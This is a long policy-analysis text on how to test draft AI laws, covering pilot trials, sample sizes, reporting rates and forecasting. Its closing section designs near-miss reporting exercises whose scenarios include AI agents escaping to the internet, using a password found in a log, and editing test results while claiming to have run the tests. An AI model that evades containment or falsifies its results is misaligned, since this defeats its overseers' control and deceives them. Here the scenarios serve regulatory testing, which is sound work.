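In a comprehension test, a researcher shows people a draft notice, takes it away and asks what they would do next. With 100 people, the result is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a notice that most readers understand from one that confuses them. The questions need right answers, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a notice was clear. A question like "What can you ask the employer for?" tests whether they understood it. Because the researcher hands people the notice, the test would have missed the main problem with New York City's hiring notices, which was that trained students couldn't find them.

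Testing a hotline takes more calls than people expect. If a hotline mishandles one complaint in ten, there is a 28% chance that a dozen test calls will all go well, and the agency would wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong. With 29 calls, the chance of catching at least one failure is 95%. The operators shouldn't know which calls are tests, but a senior official should, so that a mock complaint doesn't set off a real investigation. Mock complaints should name an invented company.

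A staged introduction applies a rule to some people or companies before others. If the regulator chooses the order by lot, the introduction is also a randomised trial of the real rule. A state with 3,000 employers that use hiring tools could apply a rule to a randomly chosen half in January and to the rest in July. For those six months, any clear difference between the two groups would very likely come from the rule. Applicants to employers in the second group wait longer for protection, which is easier to justify if the agency doesn't yet have the staff to supervise every employer at once. Some employers in the second group will prepare early, which will make the rule look less effective than it is. The legislature may have to give the agency explicit permission to treat similar companies differently.

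### Trying a draft law on companies

Open Loop, a programme supported by Meta, asks companies to try out AI rules before they become law. In its first trial, in autumn 2020, ten European companies spent four weeks applying a prototype law on risk assessment to their own AI projects, according to Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*. An American round on generative AI ran from January to April 2024 with 40 companies (Open Loop).

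The largest trial covered a draft of the EU's AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022) reports that 62 people from 53 companies spent three weeks in the summer of 2022 answering questions about selected articles on an online forum. The draft required training data to be complete and free of errors, which the companies considered unrealistic. They preferred a European Parliament amendment that required this only to the best extent possible, and the Act adopted in 2024 has similar wording.

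The companies also read about a firm that sells a machine-learning model to a hospital and had to say which was the "provider" and which the "user". Most gave the expected answer, but some pointed out that it could change if the hospital fed in its own data or built the model into a larger system. Forty-five percent disagreed that the distinction is always clear. Providers and users have different duties under the Act, so a hospital and its supplier could each think the other was responsible. A drafter can find this kind of fault in three weeks, and it is much easier to fix before the law passes.

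The trial is much weaker evidence that companies would comply, because it relied mostly on their own statements about whether they could. For example, 77% agreed that they could describe the intended purpose of their AI system, and Andrade and Zarra conclude that there is "little doubt" that providers can meet this requirement. Asking for the descriptions and having an official read them would have been a better test. In the 2020 trial, the companies did carry out the risk assessments, but the evidence that these helped came from their own feedback, and there was no comparison group.

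The participants were not typical either. Most joined by personal invitation, and 42 of the 53 companies had fewer than 50 employees. Their rewards included talks with Meta's AI researchers and, for some who continued to the next phase, advertising credits. The byline of *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023) shows that Andrade and Zarra both worked on AI policy at Meta, which has to obey the Act. A company in Meta's position benefits when a trial finds strict rules unworkable, though the complaint about error-free data may still be right, since few large datasets have no errors. A regulator should therefore design such trials itself. It may have to promise not to punish participants for what it learns, because companies already fear that joining an official sandbox won't protect them from penalties under other laws, as *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*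 (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### An experiment on developers

Many AI rules require companies to explain their systems to the people who use them. This assumes that developers can write an explanation that a nurse or a patient will understand. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) had people carry out such a rule, which the AI Act trial mostly did not do.

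The participants were 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, 63% of whom had worked as data scientists in a job, an internship or research. They received data and a working AI model for an imaginary low-cost device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each student spent about eight hours writing a general explanation of the device, like a handbook, and an explanation of one patient's result, like a handout.

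In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 124 students among six versions of a policy. Some students received one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that called for plain-language documentation. Others also received a detailed list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and writing for untrained readers at an eighth-grade level (about age 13). The versions also differed in their stated purpose, which was either to help people work with AI or to preserve people's dignity, and some gave no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, and their grades did not depend on it.

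The version of the policy that students received made little difference. They tended to include what they already knew how to produce. Many reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, but few named the organisation responsible for the device, which every version required in its first sentence. Students often claimed to have complied when they plainly had not. This is a reason to doubt the claim by 77% of companies in the Open Loop trial that they could describe their system's purpose.

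The second experiment added enforcement. In another semester, 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they didn't follow it. Compliance rose significantly on six of the nine requirements that the researchers checked. But only 20% of the students reported what personal data the device had used, and only 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm.

The explanations remained poor. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of them would probably make no sense to someone without expertise in machine learning. One student explained a result by printing a row of numbers, one for each pixel along the top of the image. Only four of the explanations for patients met the required reading level. The one clear improvement in quality from enforcement was that more students, especially those writing for nurses, considered how the device would fit into a patient's care.

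A few students did well. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and that they should see an eye specialist urgently. So the task was possible in the time available, but most students didn't know how to do it. In Schneider and Ingram's terms, they lacked capacity rather than incentive. A legislature that relied on fines to get clear explanations would probably get longer documents that patients still couldn't follow. Nahar and colleagues recommend training and more concrete guidance. A rule could also specify the required result, for example that 40 out of 50 patients who read the explanation can say what they should do next.

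The finding that the policy's wording hardly mattered is less secure than it looks. Comparing all the students with the short policy to all those with the detailed one would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 24 percentage points. If the detailed policy had raised compliance by 10 points, which a legislator would want to know, the experiment would probably have missed it.

The test of enforcement has a different weakness. The researchers did not randomly assign students to it. The students who faced enforcement took the course in a different semester, and the researchers also told them who their readers would be. The comparison is more convincing because the second policy no longer asked for the name of the responsible organisation, and this was one of the three requirements on which compliance did not rise significantly. If the second class had simply been more diligent,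 it should have done better on this requirement too.

The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without showing them to nurses or patients, and the students had no doctors or designers to consult. The results therefore apply better to a small company building an AI product without such help than to a large maker of medical devices, which would have both. The work took about 1,552 hours and cost nothing in wages because it was homework. Paying working developers $100 an hour would have cost about $155,000, which is little compared with the cost of a national rule that doesn't work.

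### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome that people either do or don't do, this formula gives the number needed in each of two equal groups:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* is the share who would do it without the measure, and *p₂* is the share who would with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a measure with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

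Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

The drafter therefore has to decide the smallest effect that would justify the rule. The same threshold belongs in the assumption register as the refuting result. If a legislature would drop a reminder that changed behaviour by less than 10 points, it has no reason to pay for a trial that can detect a two-point change.

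Trials that assign whole schools or companies need more people than trials that assign individuals, because people in the same school tend to behave alike. The usual correction multiplies the sample size *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of people per school and *r* measures how alike they are. With 20 pupils per school and an *r* of 0.05, a sample size of 385 becomes about 750.

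### A trial of chatbot reminders, from start to finish

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human (MSUToday, 2026). Suppose another state is considering the same rule. Existing evidence on reminders gives reasons to expect a small benefit and some reasons to fear harm, so the state wants a trial. The trial must run before the rule takes effect, because once it does, withholding the reminder from a comparison group would be illegal.

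**Hypothesis.** "Among adults who have used a companion chatbot for three hours without a break, reminders will raise the share who stop within 15 minutes, and stay away for at least an hour, from 50% to 60%. A rise of less than 5 points refutes this."

**Conditions.** The trial randomly assigns each user to one of four groups. One group sees no reminder, one sees a message that the chatbot isn't human, one sees a suggestion to take a break, and one sees both. California's reminder for minors combines the two messages, and a trial of the combination alone couldn't show which part worked or did harm. All four groups keep the app's usual disclaimer and its links to crisis services.

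Users should be assigned to groups when they first reach three hours, not when they sign up. If only one user in 20 talks for that long, a 10-point effect on those users becomes half a point when averaged over everyone who signed up. Detecting an effect that small would take about 157,000 people per group instead of 385.

**Outcomes.** The main outcome is whether people stop, which the company's logs record. The researchers should also measure total weekly chatbot use for 12 weeks, including use of other chatbots, because a user who closes one app may open another. Phones record this use, but participants would have to agree to share the data. The researchers can use questionnaires to ask whether people think the chatbot has feelings and whether the reminders annoy them. The answers help explain the behaviour, but users who say a reminder was helpful may still carry on talking.

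UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports researchers' warnings that such reminders could hurt lonely users and, in the most extreme cases, drive suicidal thoughts. A trial of these reminders should therefore measure distress with a standard clinical questionnaire and report the results separately for people who were isolated at the start.

Suppose 20% of isolated users would score as seriously distressed without the "not human" message. Detecting a rise to 24% takes about 1,700 isolated users who see the message and 1,700 who don't. Each half combines two of the four groups, so the trial needs 3,400 isolated users, and it could recruit the same number of users who are not isolated. These numbers are also enough to detect a 5-percentage-point change in the share of people who stop.

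The trial would be too small to detect rare harms. If reminders doubled the rate of suicide attempts from one in 1,000 users to two, detecting the increase would take about 23,500 people per group. A smaller trial that found no attempts would not show that reminders are safe, so the state would have to keep monitoring after the rule began. The researchers should also check whether more people drop out of one group than another, because the most distressed users may leave first.

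An independent committee that includes a psychiatrist checks the distress results each time another fifth of the participants has finished. Five checks at the usual 5% significance level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Using a 1.6% level at each check brings it back to about 5%. The committee could reasonably accept more false alarms, because dropping a useful reminder does less damage than continuing a harmful one, but it has to set the stopping rule before the first person joins. If the results for a message meet that rule, everyone stops receiving it. The committee should not stop the trial early because of good results, since the effect may fade. Anyone in danger gets help immediately, regardless of the trial results.

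The state writes down in advance how it will respond to each result. If reminders work without raising distress, it adopts them. If the "not human" message distresses isolated users but the suggestion to take a break does not, it keeps only the suggestion. If neither gets people to stop chatting, it drops the rule and regulates something else, such as chatbots that urge users to stay.

Showing the message costs almost nothing, but paying 6,800 people $20 each to fill in questionnaires would cost $136,000. The other main expense is staff time. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) surveyed people who had run nudge trials for American government bodies, and found that a typical trial used about six months of staff time and took 7 to 11 months to plan and run.

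A trial with adults tests New York's rule fairly directly, but gives less evidence about California's rule for minors. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to take part, which would exclude those whose parents don't know about the chatbot. Those teenagers may be the ones most at risk.

### Twelve state laws as a natural experiment

Nobody has to organise a trial to learn something from the state laws on companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues list three that are already in force, in New York, California and Hawaii. Nine more take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. A researcher can compare what changes in those nine states with what changes in states that have no such law:

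*effect = change in states with a new law − change in states without one*

Suppose 20% of teenage users in the nine states talk to a chatbot for more than three hours a day in December 2026, and 17% do a year later. In the comparison states, the figure falls from 20% to 19%. The laws' estimated effect is a fall of 2 percentage points, because 1 point of the 3-point fall would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that, without the laws, the figure would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. Surveying both groups several times before the laws start helps to check that, but there is little time, since Washington's law starts on 1 January 2027.

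The comparison is most likely to fail because companies may apply one policy nationwide, a possibility that also makes the frontier AI laws hard to study. The formula would then give an effect of zero even if the reminders work. Researchers can check for this cheaply by opening test accounts in every state and recording whether the reminders appear. If the reminders are national, it would be better to compare companies that introduced them at different times.

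The early states are also changing their rules. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that California is replacing its rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder, with much broader duties, most of which start on 1 July 2027. New York's second chatbot law begins on 1 January, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A researcher who compares the nine newcomers with either state as if its rules were fixed will get the wrong answer.

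It is also hard to find unaffected states to use as a comparison. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) mentions broader chatbot laws in Maine, New Jersey and Utah, so those three make poor comparisons. Legislatures introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), so more states may drop out of the comparison group each year. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly hurting children and deceiving adults. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT in response, the change could be mistaken for an effect of the new laws.

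Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of whole laws, including their crisis procedures and any protections for minors, not of reminders alone. The disclosure rules also differ, since California's *SB 243* requires a general notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, whereas New York requires reminders for all users. Rhode Island may be the most useful of the nine states because its law has no special duties for minors. If teenagers' behaviour changes as much there as in the other eight, those duties probably add little, though one small state isn't enough evidence to be sure.

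McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. If a law leaves out the chatbots that teenagers use most, a survey of all teenagers will find that the law had little effect, even if reminders work on the chatbots it covers.

From 2027, companion chatbot operators in California must report each year on how they refer users to crisis services (JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*). These reports will cover only one state and contain no figures from before the law took effect, so researchers will need their own surveys.

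### How tests mislead

Volunteers are often more careful or more interested than everyone else. This problem was small in the experiment on developers, where 194 of 210 students let the researchers use their work, but it is serious when a regulator invites companies to try a draft rule. The regulator can limit the damage by inviting a random sample and reporting how many refuse. If half refuse and 80% of the rest comply, the true compliance rate is between 40%, if none of the refusers would comply, and 90%, if they all would. Even a range that wide may be enough to decide, for example if the law would be worthwhile at 40% compliance.

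Short trials miss effects that fade or build up. The 12-week reminder trial is long enough to show whether people start to ignore the message, but not whether a teenager has fewer friends after two years with a chatbot. Pi and colleagues suggest combining experiments with long-term studies and close observation of how people use these systems in daily life. An easier step is to leave a small part of the comparison group without reminders for another year.

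People and companies also behave better when they know someone is watching. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A company in a trial of a draft AI rule also knows when the regulator is watching. Unannounced checks help, as do records the company already keeps for its own purposes. In the reminder trial, participants could agree to a study of "messages in the app" and learn the details afterwards.

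Small trials also tend to show much larger effects than governments achieve later. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the comparable trials run by two American government "nudge units". The 126 government trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the government ones.

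DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and government trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than to nudges working less well when governments use them. The typical group in an academic trial had 484 people, compared with 10,006 in a government trial. In a trial of the typical academic size, a measured effect has to be at least about 4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, such a trial gets a significant result only when chance roughly triples the measured effect. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers write up and publish a trial without significant results only about one time in ten, so published trials tend to overstate the effect. The government units, by contrast, had kept records of every trial, including the failures.

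Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often spoke to people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) adds that policymakers may choose a different version from the one that did best in a trial, because they have goals besides the outcome researchers measured. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), which draws on 123 trials, looks at two further reasons results vary between settings: how motivated people already were, and whether the nudge merely replaced something else they would have done.

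A drafter can use these averages to roughly discount the effect reported in a small published study. Removing 70% of the gap leaves an effect of about 3.6 points, so a government that copies the measure exactly might expect around 40% of the published effect. If it also replaces a conversation with an email, it should expect less, perhaps a sixth of the published effect. The discount applies to reminders, notices and letters, but is of little use for fines or bans, which these trials did not test.

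A trial planned around too large an expected effect can recruit too few people to detect the real one. A planner who expects the academic trials' rise of 8.7 points, from their average starting level of 26%, will recruit about 435 people per group. Detecting the government units' rise of 1.4 points, from their starting level of about 17%, takes about 11,800 per group. If the true rise is 1.4 points, a trial with 435 people per group will most likely miss it, and the legislature may abandon a measure that works. A gain of 1.4 points is small, but among a million users it is 14,000 people, and an email costs almost nothing to send.

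## What to do when no trial is possible

A law for frontier developers binds about a dozen companies, and the incidents it most needs to catch are rare. Even a perfect test result from so few companies leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose a state tries out a draft rule on 12 developers and all of them comply. If each had a probability *q* of breaking the rule, the chance of seeing all 12 comply would be (1 − *q*)^12, which falls to 5% when

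*q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22*

So at 95% confidence, the result is consistent with an underlying non-compliance rate of up to 22%.

The calculation is valid only if the 12 companies are equally likely to comply, decide independently, and would behave the same way outside a test. Independence is doubtful. If all 12 follow the advice of the same two law firms, the test covers only two independent decisions, and the limit rises to 78%.

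The 12 companies are the whole industry, so there is no doubt about what the industry did in the test, but the 22% limit concerns what they will do on later occasions. To bring the limit below 5%, the state would have to see 59 acts of compliance in a row. If each company has one reportable incident a year, that takes about five years.

A randomised trial would not help much. With six companies in each group, the number complying would have to differ by at least five between the groups for the result to be statistically significant. A measure that raised compliance from three companies in six to all six would not reach that threshold.

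### Comparable cases

Hospitals, airlines and many other organisations already have to report their own mistakes. A count of these reports can't show how many mistakes went unreported, so a researcher who wants to know how often organisations report them needs a second record, made by someone else.

Medicine has some of the best second records for checking what gets reported. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) started with harm that reviewers for the US health department's inspector general had found in patients' medical records. The hospitals' incident systems had captured 94 of these events. Federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94, and they reported five.

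With only fifteen events, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The inspector general also counted "don't know" as a failure to report. But the unreported events included two that contributed to a patient's death. When the inspector general asked about missing reports to the federal system, hospitals either wrongly believed that the event didn't meet the criteria or couldn't tell whether anyone had reported it. That looks more like confusion than concealment, though a hospital that had hidden an event would be unlikely to admit it.

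Hospitals can report only what they notice. A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that staff often applied a narrow definition of harm. If hospitals notice half the reportable events and report a third of those, the authorities hear of about one in six. This assumes that hospitals notice reportable events as often as other harm. They probably do, since Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* says hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

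Organisations seem to report more events when someone else also has a record of them. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a study in which American nursing homes reported 57% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. The hospital's record of the fall may be one reason they reported that many.

Voluntary reporting varies far more. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) puts the reporting rate for collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States at 47% from 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. Pilots have little reason to hide these collisions. In hospitals, voluntary reports pick up only about 4% of the adverse events that a search of patients' records would find, according to a 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*.

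There is rarely a second record of a cybersecurity break-in, because the company may be the only one that knows about it. In one exception, the FBI said in January 2023 that it had spent months inside the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked companies' files and demanded a ransom. The FBI could see whom Hive had attacked, and only about 20% of the victims had gone to law enforcement.

A survey of the people involved can be an unreliable second record. From 2001 to 2004, NASA's contractors interviewed more than 29,000 American pilots, who reported at least twice as many near collisions in the air as other government systems showed, according to an unnamed source quoted by CBS News. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council found too many flaws in the survey's design for anyone to use it to measure rates, so it can't establish that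 official systems catch at most half of near collisions.

Denmark has the best evidence on what makes people report. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its safety reports. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). A new law in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and protected people from prosecution based on their reports. Reports of flight incidents then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

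The Danish paper gives no baseline year for the 75% rise. If the authority measured it from the low point after 1997, when reports had halved, the rise brought them back to only about 88% of the original number. Denmark also introduced compulsion, confidentiality and immunity together, so we can't tell from the rise which of them worked. The fall after 1997 is clearer evidence for confidentiality, because disclosure seems to have been the main thing that changed.

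California has already exempted SB 53's incident reports from its public records law, but it has not adopted immunity from prosecution. The Danish evidence is a poor guide to how immunity would affect a company, because the Danish law protected individuals who feared prosecution. A developer also fears lawsuits, bad publicity and a fall in its value, so a promise not to prosecute would address only some of its concerns.

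The evidence is weakest for penalties. Hospitals risked losing some federal payments if they did not report certain infections, and they reported four of the nine events that this system covered, compared with one of the eight that state rules covered. The difference is in the direction one would expect if money matters, but with so few events it could easily be due to chance.

Other industries also show how a deadline can allow more time than it states. European aviation has the same 72-hour limit as New York's RAISE Act, and under *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) it starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. But employees have their own 72 hours to tell the organisation, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, so a report can lawfully arrive six days after a pilot noticed the problem. A drafter who copies the 72-hour limit should also specify whose awareness of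 the incident starts it.

### Forecasts

A forecasting question has to be as precise as an entry in the assumption register. One about near misses might read: "Of the near misses that state auditors find in large developers' logs for 2028, what percentage did the developer report within 72 hours of an employee first recording the event?" The question should specify the document that will settle it, such as an auditors' report due by 30 June 2029, and what happens if that report never appears.

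Even carefully worded questions often go unanswered. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used AI models to turn the plans for 39 economics papers into 14,103 forecasting questions. Each question identified the measure being tested, the outcome, the people and the unit, but only 5,307 could be matched to a result in the finished papers. A drafter can avoid this by getting an official to agree in advance to publish the number that would answer the question.

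Social scientists' forecasts during the pandemic are a reason for modesty. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a study in which 86 teams received just over three years of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and predicted each measure month by month for the year from May 2020. The study compared their forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three crude statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk that repeats past changes, and a straight line through past data.

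The scientists significantly beat all three methods on one of 12 measures and did better than the public on four. In a second tournament that November, with 120 teams and six more months of data, they beat all three methods on five measures, but a straight-line forecast of political polarisation had about half their error.

About half of the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of teams that used past data. Simple models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams did somewhat better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Newer data also helped teams that entered both tournaments, whose forecasts for the same six months had about a fifth less error when made in the autumn than in the spring.

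None of the 12 measures covered compliance with a rule, and a society's mood in a pandemic may be harder to predict than a company's response to a deadline. But behavioural scientists also overestimated the effect of nudges about threefold, and nudges are much closer to what a drafter wants to predict. The safest lesson is that an expert's forecast should be compared with a simple benchmark. For a new reporting duty, that could be the reporting rate in the closest comparable industry.

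Forecasts of the pandemic itself had similar problems. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and colleagues (2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to predict its size by the end of the year and give a range with a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts were more accurate and better at judging their own uncertainty, but they still greatly underestimated the pandemic. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models on the US CDC's official platform did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

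Combining several people's judgement can work well. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the pooled forecasts of researchers and volunteers had 11% less error than the combined models when predicting cases two weeks ahead, but did worse than the models on deaths. The human forecasters were overconfident, so a drafter should treat people's ranges as too narrow.

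### Exercises in which people play firms and agencies

Forecasters can only assign a probability to a response that somebody has thought of. A role-playing exercise helps to find responses that nobody has considered. The organiser writes a realistic incident, assigns roles such as security engineer, company lawyer, chief executive and state official, and releases the facts in stages under time pressure. Each player writes down a decision privately before the group discusses it. Otherwise, the players adopt the most senior person's view, and the organiser doesn't learn where they disagreed, for example over how the engineer and the lawyer read the law.

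Several groups should play the same incident, because the differences between them are the most useful result. If four groups count the 72 hours from when an engineer sees an alert and four count from when the lawyers finish their review, the draft is ambiguous. Players may also find options that the drafter missed. A company could describe an event as a routine software fault, or ask the regulator an informal question that doesn't start a deadline. The drafter can then decide whether the law should allow these options.

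Role-play has some record of predicting decisions. Kesten Green, in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), described six real conflicts to people who did not know how they had ended. Those who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision 64% of the time. Game theorists predicted it 37% of the time, and people using unaided judgement 28%. But the players chose from a short list of possible decisions in a dispute between parties with opposed aims, so the results may not apply to a company deciding alone whether to report something embarrassing.

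Exercises do not give probabilities. If six groups out of eight report an incident, that result is consistent with a true reporting rate anywhere from 35% to 97%. Even that range assumes that the players behave as real executives would, even though the players have no share options to lose and know that someone is watching. The count also depends on how hard a case the organiser chose, and an easier one might have led all eight groups to report.

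### Language models as simulated respondents

Researchers can now use language models in place of human participants in two ways. They can ask a model to answer as a particular person would, repeat this for thousands of imaginary people, and compare the answers of those who were shown a measure with the answers of those who weren't. Or they can give the model the plan for an experiment and ask it to predict the result.

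The direct approach has improved quickly. Vivalt compared models' forecasts with economics results that became public only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model in the study, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that about half of people choose. Its average squared error was 39% lower than that of a benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers. Its ranges were also about as reliable as stated, unlike those of the human forecasters of Covid-19 cases.

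A typical forecast error of 2.7 points can still be too large for policy. The average nudge in the American government trials had an effect of 1.4 points, so a forecast with that error couldn't show whether such a nudge was worth sending. Vivalt's errors may be smaller where effects are smaller, but a drafter shouldn't assume so.

Using a language model to role-play respondents has a more mixed record. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in a 2026 *Nature* paper, compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 American experiments involving almost 120,000 participants. According to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the paper, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but the predicted effects were about twice as large as the actual ones. The predictions were therefore more reliable for ranking two messages than for judging whether either would work well enough.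 Combining them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

Models are also worse at reproducing effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Many questions about AI rules concern interactions, such as whether immunity matters more to a small developer than to a large one.

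AI agents that give realistic survey answers may not accurately predict a policy's effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak link between how closely simulated answers match real ones and how accurately they estimate treatment effects. Research cited in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents predicted those people's answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later, but that result alone is not enough reason to rely on such agents to test a policy.

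Li and Ji had three models simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways to encourage action on climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary statistical methods fitted to the same kind of data, but their errors about the effects were twice as large. Errors were largest for what people did, rather than what they believed or supported. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11). In one model's simulations the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the instructions, apparently reflecting an assumption that people act on their beliefs.

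Choosing the instructions that best matched individual answers could make predictions of the effect on action less accurate. For one model, it raised the error from 8.4 percentage points to 44.2. The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. The warning still applies to anyone simulating developers, because companies' safety statements are public and their internal decisions mostly are not. A model that infers behaviour from statements would predict that developers report nearly everything.

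A model may also have read the result it is asked to predict, so Vivalt used only new results. Even a model that does well on familiar questions can fail on new ones. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that predictions of behaviour from written descriptions can fail badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes getting the direction of a relationship wrong. Standard checks missed these failures. A duty to report near misses by AI agents would be very new, so predictions about its effects could fail in the same way.

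Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* also notes that simulated people's answers are often less varied than real people's, as well as biased or sycophantic. Asking a model to play 1,000 company lawyers yields something close to one opinion repeated 1,000 times. These answers don't reduce the 22% limit from the test of 12 developers, because they add no decisions by real companies.

When a language model plays a policymaker, its instructions can affect its decisions more than the character it is given. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had a language model play the mayor of a city of a million people and decide each week how far to restrict businesses. In the simpler version of the epidemic, adding one paragraph about how epidemics spread cut the year's cases by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten copies without that paragraph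 increased cases by about a third. Someone simulating a regulator could therefore make it decisive or hesitant without meaning to.

Companies' incentives are the hardest thing to simulate. A model playing a general counsel can write a fluent memo about legal risk, but it has no bonus, employer or career to protect. The model's maker may also be one of the companies whose behaviour is in question.

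These models still have good uses. They can list responses to explore in an exercise, or contribute one forecast to a panel. Where some human data exist, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows how to combine a model's predictions with a real experiment to make the experiment's estimate more precise without introducing bias. This could reduce the cost of a trial with chatbot users, but it can't be done for frontier developers because there is no experiment to combine the predictions with.

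### Would developers report a near miss within 72 hours?

Suppose a state is drafting a bill that would require large developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. This would close the gap that kept the Hugging Face intrusion out of SB 53's reporting duty. The draft defines a near miss as any event in which an AI agent gets past a control meant to contain or monitor it, even if no one is harmed. The bill's sponsor predicts that developers will report, within 72 hours, at least half of the near misses they notice.

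The closest comparisons are cases where an organisation must report its own failures and someone else has checked whether it did. Hospitals reported a third of the events they had recorded and were required to report, and nursing homes reported 57% of serious falls. Developers are fewer, have better lawyers and know that the law exists, which should raise their reporting rate. But most near misses have no victim or outside witness, and neither comparison rate was limited to reports made within three days. A reasonable starting range is 20% to 60%, with 40% as the benchmark. These adjustments are judgements, so the assumption register should record each one for others to dispute.

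The range covers only near misses that developers notice. If developers fail to notice half, as hospitals did with patient harm, the state will receive reports of between 10% and 30% of all near misses.

Next comes an exercise with eight groups and six incidents that the draft might or might not cover. Charnock and colleagues mention AI agents that evaded oversight, escaped test environments and reached the open internet, so the organiser can adapt real events:

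- an agent reaches the internet through a badly configured server, downloads a harmless file and stops;
- an agent finds a password in a log and uses it to finish the task it was given;
- the monitoring system fails for nine hours, and nobody knows what the agents did;
- an agent says that it ran a test, but it edited the results;
- a contractor notices something odd on Friday evening, and the security team reads the message on Monday;
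- another company complains of strange traffic that may have come from the developer's agents.

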